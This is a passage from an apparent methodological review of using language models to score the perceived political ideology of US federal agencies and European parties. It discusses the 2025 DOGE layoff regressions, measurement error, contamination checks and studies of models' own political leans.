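Newer models could help to separate these explanations, but nobody appears to have published agency scores from a 2026 model. The only other set that seems to exist is Napolio's, from ChatGPT. A model released in 2026 would probably know more about obscure agencies than Llama 3.3 does. It would also have learned from articles about the layoffs, and perhaps from Wu's paper, so its scores could not be used to measure reputations before 2025. They could still be usefully compared with Llama's, because the FBI, the Department of Justice and the Department of Homeland Security all gained favour with Republicans and lost it with Democrats between the end of Llama's training text and 2026. If the same prompt placed those agencies further right in a new model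 than in Llama, and left the National Weather Service where it was, the scores would at least reflect changes in public opinion.

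## Using the scores to explain the federal layoffs of 2025

In February 2025, weeks into the layoffs, Adam Bonica tested whether DOGE was cutting agencies with a liberal reputation. He recorded whether each agency on his list, which Wu later used, had had layoffs. He then ran a regression to estimate how layoffs varied with each of three factors while holding the other two constant. The factors were the agency's executive survey score, staff size and annual budget. *Trump and Musk are building a new spoils system*, by Moynihan, quotes the result. The ideology score had a coefficient of −0.230 and was "by far the strongest predictor", while budget had a modest effect and staff size had no significant effect.

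*Political ideology and DOGE layoffs*, a post on the blog Policy Analysis Lab, repeats the analysis on 118 agencies with slightly newer data. Moving one unit to the right on the survey's scale, or one standard deviation, lowers the estimated probability of layoffs by 21 percentage points (a coefficient of −0.210). Two agencies as far apart as the EPA and the FBI (3.06 units) would differ by about 64 points if they had equal staff and budgets. Doubling an agency's budget adds about 4 points. Ideology, staff and budget together account for only about a quarter of the variation in layoffs.

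### Repeating the test with model scores

Wu extended the record of layoffs to 12 May 2025 and replaced the survey scores with the Agency Ideology Pairwise Scores, one model at a time. Because the outcome is a yes or a no, Wu used logistic regression, which keeps every estimated probability between 0 and 1:

ln [p / (1 − p)] = a + b × ideology + c × ln(budget) + d × ln(staff)

Here p is the probability that an agency had layoffs. The ideology coefficient b was −5.55 with Llama's scores, −4.57 with Mistral's and −5.24 with Phi-4's. If ideology made no difference, a coefficient as far from zero as any of these would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. Neither budget nor staff size had a significant effect.

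Although Wu's prompt asked which agency was more liberal, high scores must mean conservative agencies, because the scores correlate positively with the survey's, in which liberal agencies have negative numbers. The negative coefficients therefore mean that DOGE tended to spare conservative agencies, which agrees with Bonica's results.

In two otherwise identical regressions, ideology had a coefficient of −4.27 with Llama's scores and −1.20 with the survey's. These can't be compared directly because the size of a coefficient depends on the scale of the measure. One unit is probably a much bigger step on Llama's scale. It may be the whole distance from the most liberal agency to the most conservative, if Wu rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 as in the study of senators. Dividing each coefficient by its standard error removes the unit and gives −3.2 for Llama and −3.5 for the survey, so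 the two predict layoffs about equally well.

This repetition adds less evidence than it seems to, because the models' scores correlate with the survey's at 0.80 to 0.90. In Policy Analysis Lab's figures, the ideology coefficient is 5.4 times its standard error, and a ratio of about 2 is enough for statistical significance. Scores that merely copied the survey with random errors, and correlated with it at 0.80, would still have a ratio of about 4. A regression that included both a model's scores and the survey's would test whether the model's scores add information, but Wu does not report one. If Llama's scores still predicted layoffs in that regression, the ways they differ from the executives' views would contain real information, perhaps about reputations that had changed since 2014.

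### What counts as a layoff

Bonica used a yes-or-no measure because reliable numbers were often unavailable. An agency counts as having had layoffs whether it forced out a small part of its staff or most of it, and employees who accepted a buyout don't count. The measure therefore leaves out most of the departures in 2025. According to *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, nearly 378,000 people left 22 major agencies that year. About 34% had taken an offer to resign later in return for paid leave, while formal reductions in force and dismissals of probationary staff made up about 3.5% of the departures. Almost two-thirds of those who left did so in the second half of the year, after Wu's record ends.

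GAO's figures for the whole year allow a rough check against the executive survey scores:

| Agency | Survey score, 2014 | Change in civilian staff, December 2024 to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency | −1.51 | −23.7% |
| Department of Education | −1.44 | −45.6% |
| Department of State | −0.72 | −13.4% |
| Department of Justice | −0.34 | −8.8% |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | 0.67 | −7.3% |
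| Department of Defense | 1.88 | −10.7% |

The cuts generally fit Bonica's finding, but ideology explains little about their size. The Department of Education lost almost twice the share of its staff that the EPA did, although executives placed the two close together ideologically. The Department of Defense shrank by a larger share than Justice or Veterans Affairs, and its 83,000 lost jobs were nearly a third of the total.

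### Agencies as knowledge institutions

Wu also wanted to test a newer idea that the 2014 survey did not cover. It comes from Curtis Yarvin, a writer influential on the American far right, who calls universities, the media and the civil service "the Cathedral" and argues that progressives have captured them and that they should be dissolved. Vice President JD Vance has referred to his ideas. To test whether DOGE had cut agencies that people see as knowledge institutions, Wu had Llama compare the same 123 agencies again, this time on that trait. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Department of Education, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and NASA ranked highest.

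The prompt has Llama choose which agency people are more likely to see as "producing knowledge, distributing knowledge, and/or supporting knowledge institutions", such as universities, the media and civil society groups. This combines at least three questions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics produces and publishes knowledge but does little to support universities. USAID mostly did the reverse, paying for schools and civil society groups abroad. The Central Intelligence Agency produces a great deal of knowledge but keeps most of it secret. Because of the "and/or", Llama could apply a different part of the definition to each pair, and the final scores don't show which part is related to layoffs.

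Wu's regressions gave these coefficients, with standard errors in brackets:

| Measures in the regression | Ideology | Knowledge institution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge only | | 5.00 (1.21) |
| Knowledge and Llama's ideology scores | −4.27 (1.33) | 3.21 (1.34) |
| Knowledge and survey ideology scores | −1.20 (0.34) | 2.98 (1.34) |

Agencies with higher knowledge scores were more likely to have layoffs. That association shrinks by more than a third when the regression includes ideology, and the remaining estimate of 3.21 is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 5.8. Yarvin's complaint is that progressives control the knowledge institutions, so his theory doesn't treat knowledge and ideology as separate reasons for cutting an agency.

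The ideology scores can be compared with a human survey, but Wu acknowledges that the knowledge scores have no benchmark, and only one model produced them. The yes-or-no measure of layoffs would also count an agency that shrank only through resignations as having had none. This is a particular problem for science agencies. The American Institute of Physics reports that 63% of NASA's departures in 2025 came through the deferred resignation programme, compared with less than 20% at NIH.

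### The case for asking a model after the event

Wu's main argument is that hindsight can distort experts' judgments. An expert who has watched DOGE dismantle USAID can't recover the opinion they would have given in December 2024, and may now remember the agency as more liberal than they thought it was. Llama 3.3, which dates from that month, is a fixed if imperfect record of what people had written by then, and researchers can ask it questions that nobody had thought of until the layoffs began. They can also get answers quickly enough to test an explanation while events are still unfolding.

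Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, recommend the same precaution to economists who use models for forecasting. They advise choosing a model with published parameters and testing it only on documents that appeared after its release. Telling a newer model to ignore later events is not a reliable substitute. They cite a study in which Llama 2, asked to predict the risks facing companies from their earnings calls of autumn 2019, mentioned Covid-19 in more than a quarter of cases.

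Wu sets two conditions for using a model in place of experts. The first is a substantive theory, meaning strong theory or real-world evidence that the quality being measured should matter for the outcome. The second is a measurement gap, meaning researchers can't survey the right people now but could have before the event. If nobody could have surveyed them earlier either, the training text probably contains too little about their views.

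Wu also lists objections, including that a model may misplace agencies that people seldom write about. The training text lacks the inside knowledge that federal executives have, and outsiders usually can't inspect it. An expert can express uncertainty about an obscure agency, but a model's uncertainty is hard to measure. Wu considers the lack of outside validation for new measures perhaps the most important problem.

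The two conditions don't solve that problem, because neither requires human ratings. A plausible theory is also easy to find once a researcher knows which agencies lost staff. The measurement gap is probably smaller for knowledge than for ideology. Learning that DOGE had cut the NSF might change how liberal an expert thinks the agency is, but is unlikely to change whether the expert thinks it supports research. A survey taken now might therefore be a reasonable check on the knowledge scores.

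### Plans announced before the models' release

Text from before February 2025 can't show which agencies later lost staff, but it can show which ones Trump's allies wanted to cut. Wu notes that people expected job cuts after the November 2024 election, and some of the plans predated the election. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published Project 2025, its programme for the next Republican president, in April 2023, eight months before Llama's stated cutoff. The programme included abolishing the Department of Education. According to *2025 United States federal mass layoffs* on Kris Yotam's wiki, CNN found that 36 of the administration's first 53 executive orders followed the programme.

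Text about these plans belongs in a measure of how people perceived agencies at the end of 2024, since experts would have read about the plans too. But articles about the plans may have led Llama to place the Department of Education further left, in which case the department's score would predict the cuts partly because it reflected their announcement. The 2014 survey doesn't have this problem because it predates Trump's first campaign. In this respect, Bonica's result is better evidence than Wu's that an agency's long-standing reputation predicts layoffs.

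A researcher could measure how much the ideology scores overlap with the plans for cuts by asking Llama which agencies a second Trump administration would be most likely to cut, then adding those scores to the regression. If the ideology coefficient fell to almost zero, the ideology scores would explain little about the layoffs beyond what the plans explain.

### Ideology or the president's priorities

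As Jacobs and Wallach argue, successful prediction is better evidence that a measure is useful than that it measures what it is supposed to. Several things besides perceived ideology could have produced the same pattern, and controlling for budget and staff size does not rule out any of them.

An agency's field may also explain whether it had layoffs. GAO reports that the hiring restrictions of early 2025 allowed exemptions for immigration enforcement, national security and public safety. Those exemptions applied to hiring, not dismissals, but they show which fields the administration wanted to protect. Most of the agencies at the conservative end of the 2014 survey work in these fields, so a simple marker for security agencies might predict layoffs nearly as well as an ideology score. Repeating the regression without those agencies would show whether ideology still predicts layoffs among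 the rest.

The scores may also reflect how much the parties fight over an agency, but partisan conflict alone can't explain the cuts. ICE is among the most contested agencies, yet it reportedly grew by 120% by January 2026, according to a policy brief from American University. The brief describes the agencies with the deepest cuts as those "perceived as hostile" to Trump's policy agenda. Such hostility usually goes with a liberal reputation, but not always. Moynihan's *The Shutdown Shitshow* describes a further round of layoffs during the government shutdown of October 2025, including at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. That agency belongs to the conservative Department of Homeland Security but had contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election.

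Trump said the layoffs in that later round would be "Democrat-oriented", which supports Bonica's interpretation of at least that round. But a rule that doesn't mention politics could have a similar effect. Moynihan reports Bonica's later observation that employees whom the government classes as non-essential, and who were therefore eligible for the shutdown layoffs, work disproportionately in liberal agencies. Officials may have chosen that rule because of whom it would affect, but a regression can't show their reasons, and Wu makes no claim about causes.

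### Finding a predictor by chance

Asking Llama about a new quality costs so little that a researcher could try dozens. Suppose someone tries 20 qualities that have nothing to do with layoffs or with one another. The chance that at least one of them appears significant at the usual 5% level is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Wu's knowledge coefficient has a p-value of about 0.026 when the regression includes the survey scores. If a researcher tested 20 irrelevant qualities, the chance that at least one would have a p-value that low is about 41%. Wu reports a single prompt for knowledge, and warns that repeatedly refining prompts could yield measures that appear to correlate with events but have no basis in theory. The risk is greater for later researchers, who already know which agencies had layoffs.

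In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much a researcher's choice of model and prompt wording can change a study's conclusions. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science studies, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. By choosing among the models and a handful of rewordings, a researcher could have made 94.4% of the non-existent effects look statistically significant. Researchers with no intent to mislead would still have reached a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the best models. The models were labelling texts rather than recalling reputations, so these percentages may not apply to scores for agencies.

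Scores for an irrelevant quality could predict layoffs, and not just by chance, if Llama associates that quality with liberals. If asked which agency employs more vegetarians, for example, Llama might well rank the Peace Corps above the Department of the Army, and the resulting scores would probably predict layoffs. Researchers could test whether the knowledge scores predict layoffs any better than scores from a few deliberately irrelevant questions like this one. They could also publish their prompts and choice of models before running the regression.

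### Errors in a model-made variable

Errors in an explanatory variable distort a regression even when they are completely random. Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, give the standard result for the simplest case:

estimated coefficient = true coefficient × σ²_X / (σ²_X + σ²_η)

Here σ²_X is the variance of the true quality and σ²_η is the variance of the errors. If errors make up 20% of the variation in the scores, the estimated coefficient is 20% closer to zero than the true one. Canen and Enamorado reanalysed a study that used a model to measure gendered language in German parliamentary speeches. After they corrected for error, most of the estimated effects grew by 50 to 100%.

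By this reasoning, Wu's ideology coefficients are too small. But Ludwig and colleagues point out that errors related to the outcome can push an estimate in either direction. If text about planned cuts led Llama to place the agencies that were later targeted further to the left, ideology would look more important than it was.

Errors in the ideology scores affect the knowledge result as well. Part of the original coefficient of 5.00 presumably belongs to ideology, because it fell when Wu added the ideology scores. A perfect measure of ideology would have removed all of that part. An imperfect one leaves behind a share of

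(1 − λ) / (1 − λρ²)

Here λ is the share of the variation in the ideology scores that is accurate, and ρ is the correlation between knowledge and true ideology. If λ is 0.8 and ρ is 0.5 or −0.5, controlling for the scores removes three-quarters of the part of the knowledge coefficient that is due to ideology. Adding Llama's ideology scores lowered the coefficient by 1.79, to 3.21, so the remaining quarter would be about 0.60. Subtracting that too would give a coefficient of about 2.6, which is on the edge of significance with a standard error of at least 1.34. This is only a rough guide, since the formula is exact only for linear regression and Wu doesn't report ρ.

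The usual remedy is to have people rate a random sample of the items. The researcher compares their ratings with the model's, estimates how the model's errors relate to the other variables and corrects the regression. Ludwig and colleagues tried this in regressions with the topic of congressional bills as the outcome. With human labels for 250 of 5,000 bills, the corrected estimates were reliably unbiased and more precise than estimates from the 250 bills alone, and samples of 125 also worked. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) adds that such corrections can be more efficient if researchers keep the model's probability for every possible answer, not just the most likely one.

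Wu's list has 123 agencies, so a sample of the size that Ludwig and colleagues tested would cover all of them. Smaller samples are risky. In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) found that correction methods trade off bias against random error. Baumann and colleagues found that the corrections reduced false discoveries but could raise the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. The 2014 survey already covers ideology for every agency on the list, but nobody collected knowledge ratings before the layoffs, and anyone who rated the agencies now would know the outcome.

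Canen and Enamorado propose a correction that needs no human ratings. It uses several measures of the same quality to correct one another, which works only if their errors are unrelated. The errors in the three models' scores are almost certainly related, since the scores depart from the survey in the same directions. Ludwig and colleagues reject the approach for language models in general because the models' training texts overlap so much.

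### Reading the ranking as fact

People can easily quote an agency's score without the word "perceived" or its source. A reader who sees only a list of "the most liberal agencies" may not learn that it came from one model's answers to one loosely worded question. ZME Science, for example, misstated the source of Bonica's data. It reported that his research had surveyed more than 1,500 federal executives, when he had used the survey that other scholars ran in 2014.

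People already use measures of federal employees' politics in arguments about the civil service. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, asked a dozen agencies for senior career employees' emails containing words such as "Trump" and "Biden". Its paper, *95% of Career Federal Employees Who Email about Politics at Work*, argues that career staff are out of step with the public and will make it harder for Trump to carry out his agenda. But people who email about politics at work are unlikely to be typical of their colleagues. A language model's ranking of agencies could be used to make the same argument, and would be much cheaper to produce than the institute's measure.

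A Republican familiar with the plans for the 2025 cuts told Wired that they were about "destroying a liberal power base", a remark Moynihan quotes. An official with that aim could identify the EPA as a target without a language model's ranking. The ranking would be more useful for choosing among little-known agencies, but their scores may be based on little more than their names.

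## European parties: do models repeat the experts' scores?

European political parties offer a better test than US agencies of whether a language model repeats published scores, because experts, voters and coders of election manifestos have placed many of the same parties and their placements sometimes differ. *Mapping (A)Ideology* (Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared all three sets of placements with the answers of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model.

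The researchers gave the model only each party's name, in the original language, and its country. For each of the nine European Parliament election years from 1979 to 2019, they paired every party with every other, including those in other countries, and asked the model which was more right-wing that year. They did not allow ties. For 2009, the 229 parties in the expert survey alone made 26,106 pairs. The researchers ran the exercise seven times, with 93.23% agreement between runs. They kept the most common answer for each pair and turned these answers into scores with a Bradley-Terry model.

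The expert benchmark is the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists place parties from 0 (left) to 10 (right). The voter benchmark combines national surveys that ask people where the parties stand. The third benchmark comes from the Manifesto Project, whose coders assign each statement in a party's election manifesto to a policy category. Its standard left-right score compares the shares of the manifesto in right-wing and left-wing categories. *Online Appendix for Mapping (A)Ideology*, by Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues, reports the correlations below.

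| Year | GPT-3.5 and experts | GPT-3.5 and voters | GPT-3.5 and manifestos | Experts and voters | Experts and manifestos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | – | 0.75 | 0.49 | – | – |
| 1984 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 1989 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 1994 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| 1999 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| 2004 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
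| 2009 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| 2014 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 2019 | 0.78 | – | 0.59 | – | 0.73 |

GPT-3.5's scores match the experts' scores much better than they match the manifestos in every year. It is less clear whether they are also closer to the experts' scores than to the voters', because they matched both about equally well until 1999 and the later voter surveys cover far fewer parties than the expert survey. In another pair of surveys from around 2009, each covering 149 parties, GPT-3.5's correlations with experts and with voters were both between 0.65 and 0.70.

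### Reputation or programme

Di Leo and colleagues conclude that the model's scores reflect a party's reputation more than its policies. Experts and voters can draw on anything they know about a party, including its leaders, its allies and its record in government, whereas a manifesto contains only what the party chose to publish. If a model's scores match those from experts and voters but not those from manifestos, they probably reflect where people believe the party stands.

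A regression on 873 cases with both expert and manifesto scores supports this. Leaving aside differences between countries and years, the expert scores explain 68% of the variation in GPT-3.5's scores and the manifesto scores explain 35%. The two together explain 69%, so the manifesto scores add almost nothing to what the expert scores explain.

However, the standard manifesto score is a poor summary of what parties promise. On its scale from −100 to 100, the Greek Communist Party's 2009 manifesto scored 70.59, far to the right, which Di Leo and colleagues attribute to a probable typing mistake. Removing that party and one other Greek party raises the correlation between GPT-3.5's scores and the manifesto scores in Southern Europe from −0.11 to 0.55. One alternative formula for scoring the same coded manifestos raises the overall 2009 correlation from 0.45 to 0.69, and another lowers it to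 about zero. Some of the disagreement between GPT-3.5 and the manifestos may therefore come from the scoring method.

### Newer models move towards the experts

Di Leo and colleagues repeated the comparisons with other models. These are the correlations for 2009:

| Model | Experts | Voters | Manifestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
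| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.35 |

Averaged over all the years, GPT-4o's correlation with the experts is 0.91 and GPT-3.5's is 0.77. Their correlations with the manifestos are closer, at 0.56 for GPT-4o and 0.51 for GPT-3.5. Meta trained both versions of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the gap between them comes from how much of that text each retained or could use.

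Several open-source models failed at this task. Scores from Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B correlated at no more than 0.39 with any benchmark. Falcon 7B answered "Party 1" every time, and OLMo did not follow the instructions. Falcon's and OLMo's failures were in the format of their answers, so they show little about what those models had learned about parties.

Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) repeated the task with recent models in *JEV versus LLMs*. JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers rather than text, matched the experts' scores better than GPT-3.5 had. It matched them about as well as GPT-6 Luna, a current low-cost OpenAI model.

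### The search for copied scores

Di Leo and colleagues tested for contamination by looking for the benchmark data in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. They searched the indexes of 103 releases, covering about ten years, for links to the benchmark projects' data files and PDFs, then checked the data files by hand.

Di Leo and colleagues found nothing from the combined voter survey. Most of the archive's attempts to fetch the Chapel Hill data files had ended in a redirect or an error. The 51 successful attempts all date from 2017, and they say the files retrieved mainly contained descriptions of the data. Most of the PDFs were codebooks and other documentation. They concluded that the scores were either irretrievable or in a format that models cannot read.

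This makes it unlikely that the models learned the scores from the original data files in Common Crawl, but they could have learned them in other ways. The search excluded ordinary web pages and plain text files, which are much closer to typical training data. The example code in the appendix searches only the Manifesto Project's own website, so a similar search for the expert scores would miss a copy in an article's appendix or on a researcher's personal page. Developers may also train on books and journals that are not in Common Crawl.

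A model could learn the experts' judgements without seeing their scores. Wikipedia's articles about parties usually give a position such as "centre-right" near the top, often citing political scientists, and journal articles describe parties in similar terms. A model that had learned thousands of these descriptions could put the parties in nearly the same order as the experts, and searching for data files would not detect this. That is not a problem for a researcher who wants to know how informed people perceive a party. But the model's agreement would be poor evidence that the experts are right, because their judgements would be part of what it had learned.

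Outsiders cannot check the training text of GPT-4o or Llama, because the developers do not publish it. OLMo's developers publish theirs, and about three-quarters of it comes from Common Crawl. But OLMo produced no usable answers, so it has no scores to compare with its training text.

### Evidence from changes and mistakes

The changes in GPT-3.5's scores between elections are better evidence against simple copying. Expert scores change from one survey to the next, so if the model had memorised them year by year, its scores should have changed in the same way. But between consecutive election years, the changes in its scores were mostly unrelated to the changes in the experts' scores. The model could still have memorised one position per party and repeated it for every year.

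GPT-3.5's scores correlated well with the experts' scores in each year but contained almost no information about which parties had moved. The human measures do little better, since those based on experts, voters and manifestos mostly disagree about when parties move. ChatGPT's yearly scores for US agencies may also fail to show which agencies moved.

GPT-3.5's largest errors also look more like guesses than copies. Di Leo and colleagues identified the five parties that most reduced its 2009 correlation with the experts. Among them, GPT-3.5 placed Bulgaria's Movement for Rights and Freedoms far to the left, while the experts put it near the centre, at 4.27 out of 10. It placed the Galician Nationalist Bloc slightly right of the average party, while the experts gave it 2.36. It placed Portugal's Democratic Unitarian Coalition, an alliance led by the Communist Party, only slightly left of average,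 while the experts gave it 0.67. Di Leo and colleagues see no systematic pattern in the errors, but guessing from the parties' names could easily produce these three.

For elections held after GPT-3.5's training text ended in September 2021, the model's scores correlated with the manifesto scores at about 0.5, much as they had for earlier years. The model cannot have memorised scores for manifestos that did not yet exist. But most established parties keep roughly the same position from one election to the next, so knowing their old reputations would be enough to produce this result.

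Rovny, Polk and colleagues have since published a 2024 round of the Chapel Hill survey, which would allow a similar test against experts. The most useful cases would be new parties and those that have moved since 2019, because a model that had memorised the 2019 scores would still do well on the rest. The test matters most for models like GPT-4o, because the evidence from changes and mistakes comes only from GPT-3.5. A newer model's closer match with the experts could reflect better knowledge of the parties or better recall of the survey.

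### Wording matters more than chance

Some changes to the setup clearly affected GPT-3.5's scores, although Di Leo and colleagues call the scores insensitive to it. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 made almost no difference, and the two sets of scores correlated at about 0.98 or higher. Swapping the order of the parties in half the pairs had a larger effect, and the new scores correlated with the original ones at 0.91 to 0.96.

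Asking which party was more left-wing had a larger effect. The answers should have been the exact reverse of the original answers, but the resulting scores correlated with the original scores at only 0.78 to 0.92. Three runs with the same wording had correlated with each other at more than 0.998, even at the higher temperature.

When the researchers added four correct answers from the expert survey to the 2009 prompt as examples, the correlation with the experts' scores fell from 0.78 to 0.44. They tried only one set of examples for one year, so another set might have lowered the correlation less.

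Di Leo and colleagues report an average probability of 99.97% for the model's answers and suggest that it may be overconfident. But the code in their appendix records the probability of the first token in each reply. "Party 1" and "Party 2" start with the same word, so the figure probably shows only that the model was almost certain to begin with "Party", and not how confident it was in its choice between the two.

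Denney and DiGiuseppe give more useful figures for newer models. On the party comparisons, 74% of GPT-6 Luna's probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 16% for the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B. GPT-6 Luna's probabilities also predicted agreement with the experts less well than JEV's did.

### When the model reads the manifesto

In *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding*, Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the text of 235 manifestos in 21 languages. Each model summarised in English what each manifesto said about a given issue. Each model then scored all three summaries from 1 to 7, using a description of every point on the scale, or answered "NA" if the summary gave no clear position. The researchers ran the scoring with and without worked examples and averaged the results,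 up to 18 scores for each party and issue.

| Issue | Models and experts | Two halves of an expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes and public spending | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Social issues | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Immigration | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| European Union | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Environment | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Decentralisation | 0.49 | 0.78 |

The last column shows how well two random halves of the experts in one survey agreed. Benoit and colleagues treat this agreement as an upper limit for the models, but both halves contain random error. If the two halves correlate at 0.88, a measure with no error would correlate with either of them at √0.88, or about 0.94. On most issues, the models agree with the experts about as well as another panel of experts would, which leaves some room for improvement.

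These results suggest that a party's manifesto and its reputation agree on most issues. Models that read the manifestos came much closer to the experts' scores than the Manifesto Project's hand-coded scores did. On taxes and spending, for example, the hand-coded scores correlate with the experts' at less than 0.6. Much of the gap that Di Leo and colleagues found between GPT-3.5 and the manifestos therefore probably comes from how the Manifesto Project turns its counts into a left-right score.

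Decentralisation is the clear exception. Experts place parties along the whole scale, but nearly all the manifestos favour giving more power to regions. Benoit and colleagues suggest that parties avoid stating an unpopular position and that experts recognise when they do. The same pattern appears, less strongly, on the environment.

The low correlation on decentralisation is also good evidence that the models used the text. If they had relied on each party's reputation, their scores would probably have matched the experts' on this issue too. Benoit and colleagues also removed party names from the summaries and had GPT-4o score them again. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.99.

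That check covers only the scoring step. The models that wrote the summaries had read the full manifestos, including party names, and a party's reputation could have influenced what they wrote. In its summaries, GPT-4o sometimes inferred a position from the manifesto's general outlook when the text did not state one. Removing the names before summarizing would be a stricter test, although distinctive policies might still identify some parties.

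Benoit and colleagues also asked three chatbots whether they might draw on survey scores from their training. The chatbots' answers are weak evidence, since a model can be wrong about its own training, as gpt-oss-120b was about its training cutoff.

Giving models the relevant facts can also improve their placements on a scale. Attia and Chudziak found that models were better at ordering Japanese and South Korean parties than at placing them on the scale. When they repeated the test with every party's correct level stated in the prompt, correct placements rose from 22% to 96%. The task was easy because the prompt contained the answer, but the result shows that the models could use the scale when they had the facts.

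### What a model could read about an agency

Supplying the model with documents would solve several problems with the agency scores. A researcher would know who wrote the evidence and when, and could edit a passage to see whether the score changed. The model could also return "NA" when the documents showed no political position. Benoit and colleagues' models returned "NA" for 31% of the immigration scores and 6% of the environment scores.

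The choice of documents would determine what the score measures. An agency's proposed rules, strategic plans, budget requests and guidance letters set out its stated aims under a particular president. Guidance letters would be especially useful for the Department of Education, whose informal policymaking is missing from the data on White House reviews. But agencies write these documents strategically, much as parties do when they write about decentralisation.

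Nearly everything the EPA publishes is about the environment, so a model might also mistake the subject for a liberal position. *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (Corti and Siraj, 2026) addresses a similar problem in manifestos from the 2024 European election by separating a party's position on the environment from how much attention it gives the issue. Removing the EPA's name would not help much, because the subject would still identify the agency.

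A researcher could measure perceived ideology by giving the model what other people wrote or said about an agency. Speeches by members of Congress, for instance, would show separately how Republicans and Democrats described the FBI in 2014 and in 2023. The score would then reflect how a known group saw the agency at a known date. Wu's prompt doesn't specify a group or a date.

Benoit and colleagues tested their method on 23 coalition agreements between governing parties, which, like most agencies, lack expert scores for comparison. In theory, the agreed policy on each issue should lie between the positions of the parties. The models' scores met this expectation 64% of the time, compared with 38% for hand-coded scores. A similar test for agencies could use the EPA's Office of Air, whose rules should score further right under Trump than under Obama if Acs's estimates are correct.

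Documents would probably help most with obscure agencies. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board publishes its safety recommendations for nuclear weapons sites, so a model could read those instead of guessing from the name. The model might well answer "NA", which would be more useful than a guess.

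## Political figures described by models from different makers and in different languages

None of the studies of agencies or parties tests whether a model's own lean affects where it places an institution. Researchers have measured these leans in several ways, including one that doesn't ask the model for an opinion. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people in the six official UN languages, then measured how favourable each description was. The models came from companies and research groups in the US, China, Russia, France, Germany, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

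For a 2024 preprint, Buyl and colleagues first asked a model something an ordinary user might ask, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". They then opened a new conversation with the same model, attributed the description to "someone", and asked what the writer probably thinks of the person, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". In one example, Claude described Snowden as a former contractor who leaked classified information and started a global debate about privacy, then rated that description "neutral". In early trials, the researchers also asked models directly for a moral evaluation, but the models often refused.

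The same model writes the description and rates it, so a low score could come from a hostile description or from a harsh rating of a fair one, and the method can't separate the two.

The researchers also checked whether each model had described the right person by comparing its description with the person's Wikipedia summary. The Chinese model Baichuan described Dmitry Pavlov as a physiologist known for his work with dogs, which is evidently a description of Ivan Pavlov. About 14% of the responses failed this check, and after further filtering 257,417 of 307,307 remained. A study of agencies could use the same check to drop those that a model can't describe correctly, instead of including guesses based on their names.

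### Differences by maker, country and language

To find patterns among thousands of people, Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4 read each person's English Wikipedia summary and assign political tags, such as support for or opposition to the European Union. GPT-4 chose from 61 tags adapted from the Manifesto Project's categories. Nobody checked the tags systematically, but any mistakes apply equally to all 19 models.

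Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Chinese models were especially critical of people who oppose the Chinese government. The contrast was clearest between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese. The people the American models described much more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those the Chinese models described more favourably were mostly Soviet, Russian, North Korean and Chinese leaders.

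Models from the same country differed too. Among the American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to people with progressive social values, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. In China, Alibaba's Qwen was more internationally oriented than Baidu's Wenxiaoyan.

Descriptions also varied by language. They were more critical of the West in Russian and more favourable to China in Chinese, averaged over all the models that could answer in each language. But the effects of language and country are hard to separate, because YandexGPT supports only Russian and English while Claude supports all six languages. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes, because most developers publish too little about how they build their models. One of the researchers, Tijl De Bie, said in *AI models tend to reflect the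 political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) that the effects may be relatively small in isolation.

The study measures how favorably models describe political figures, which is different from where they place those figures on the political spectrum. One model might describe Bernie Sanders favorably and another unfavorably, yet both could place him at the left end of the Senate. Two models could likewise differ on whether ICE does good work but both describe its reputation as conservative.

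How favourably a model evaluates an agency could still affect where it places that agency. A researcher could test this by running the two-step procedure on Wu's 123 agencies and comparing the results with how the models' placements differ from the executive survey scores. If a model placed the agencies it described warmly closer to the centre than the executives did, but didn't do so for the others, evaluation would probably be part of the reason.

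### Models' own lean depends on the comparison

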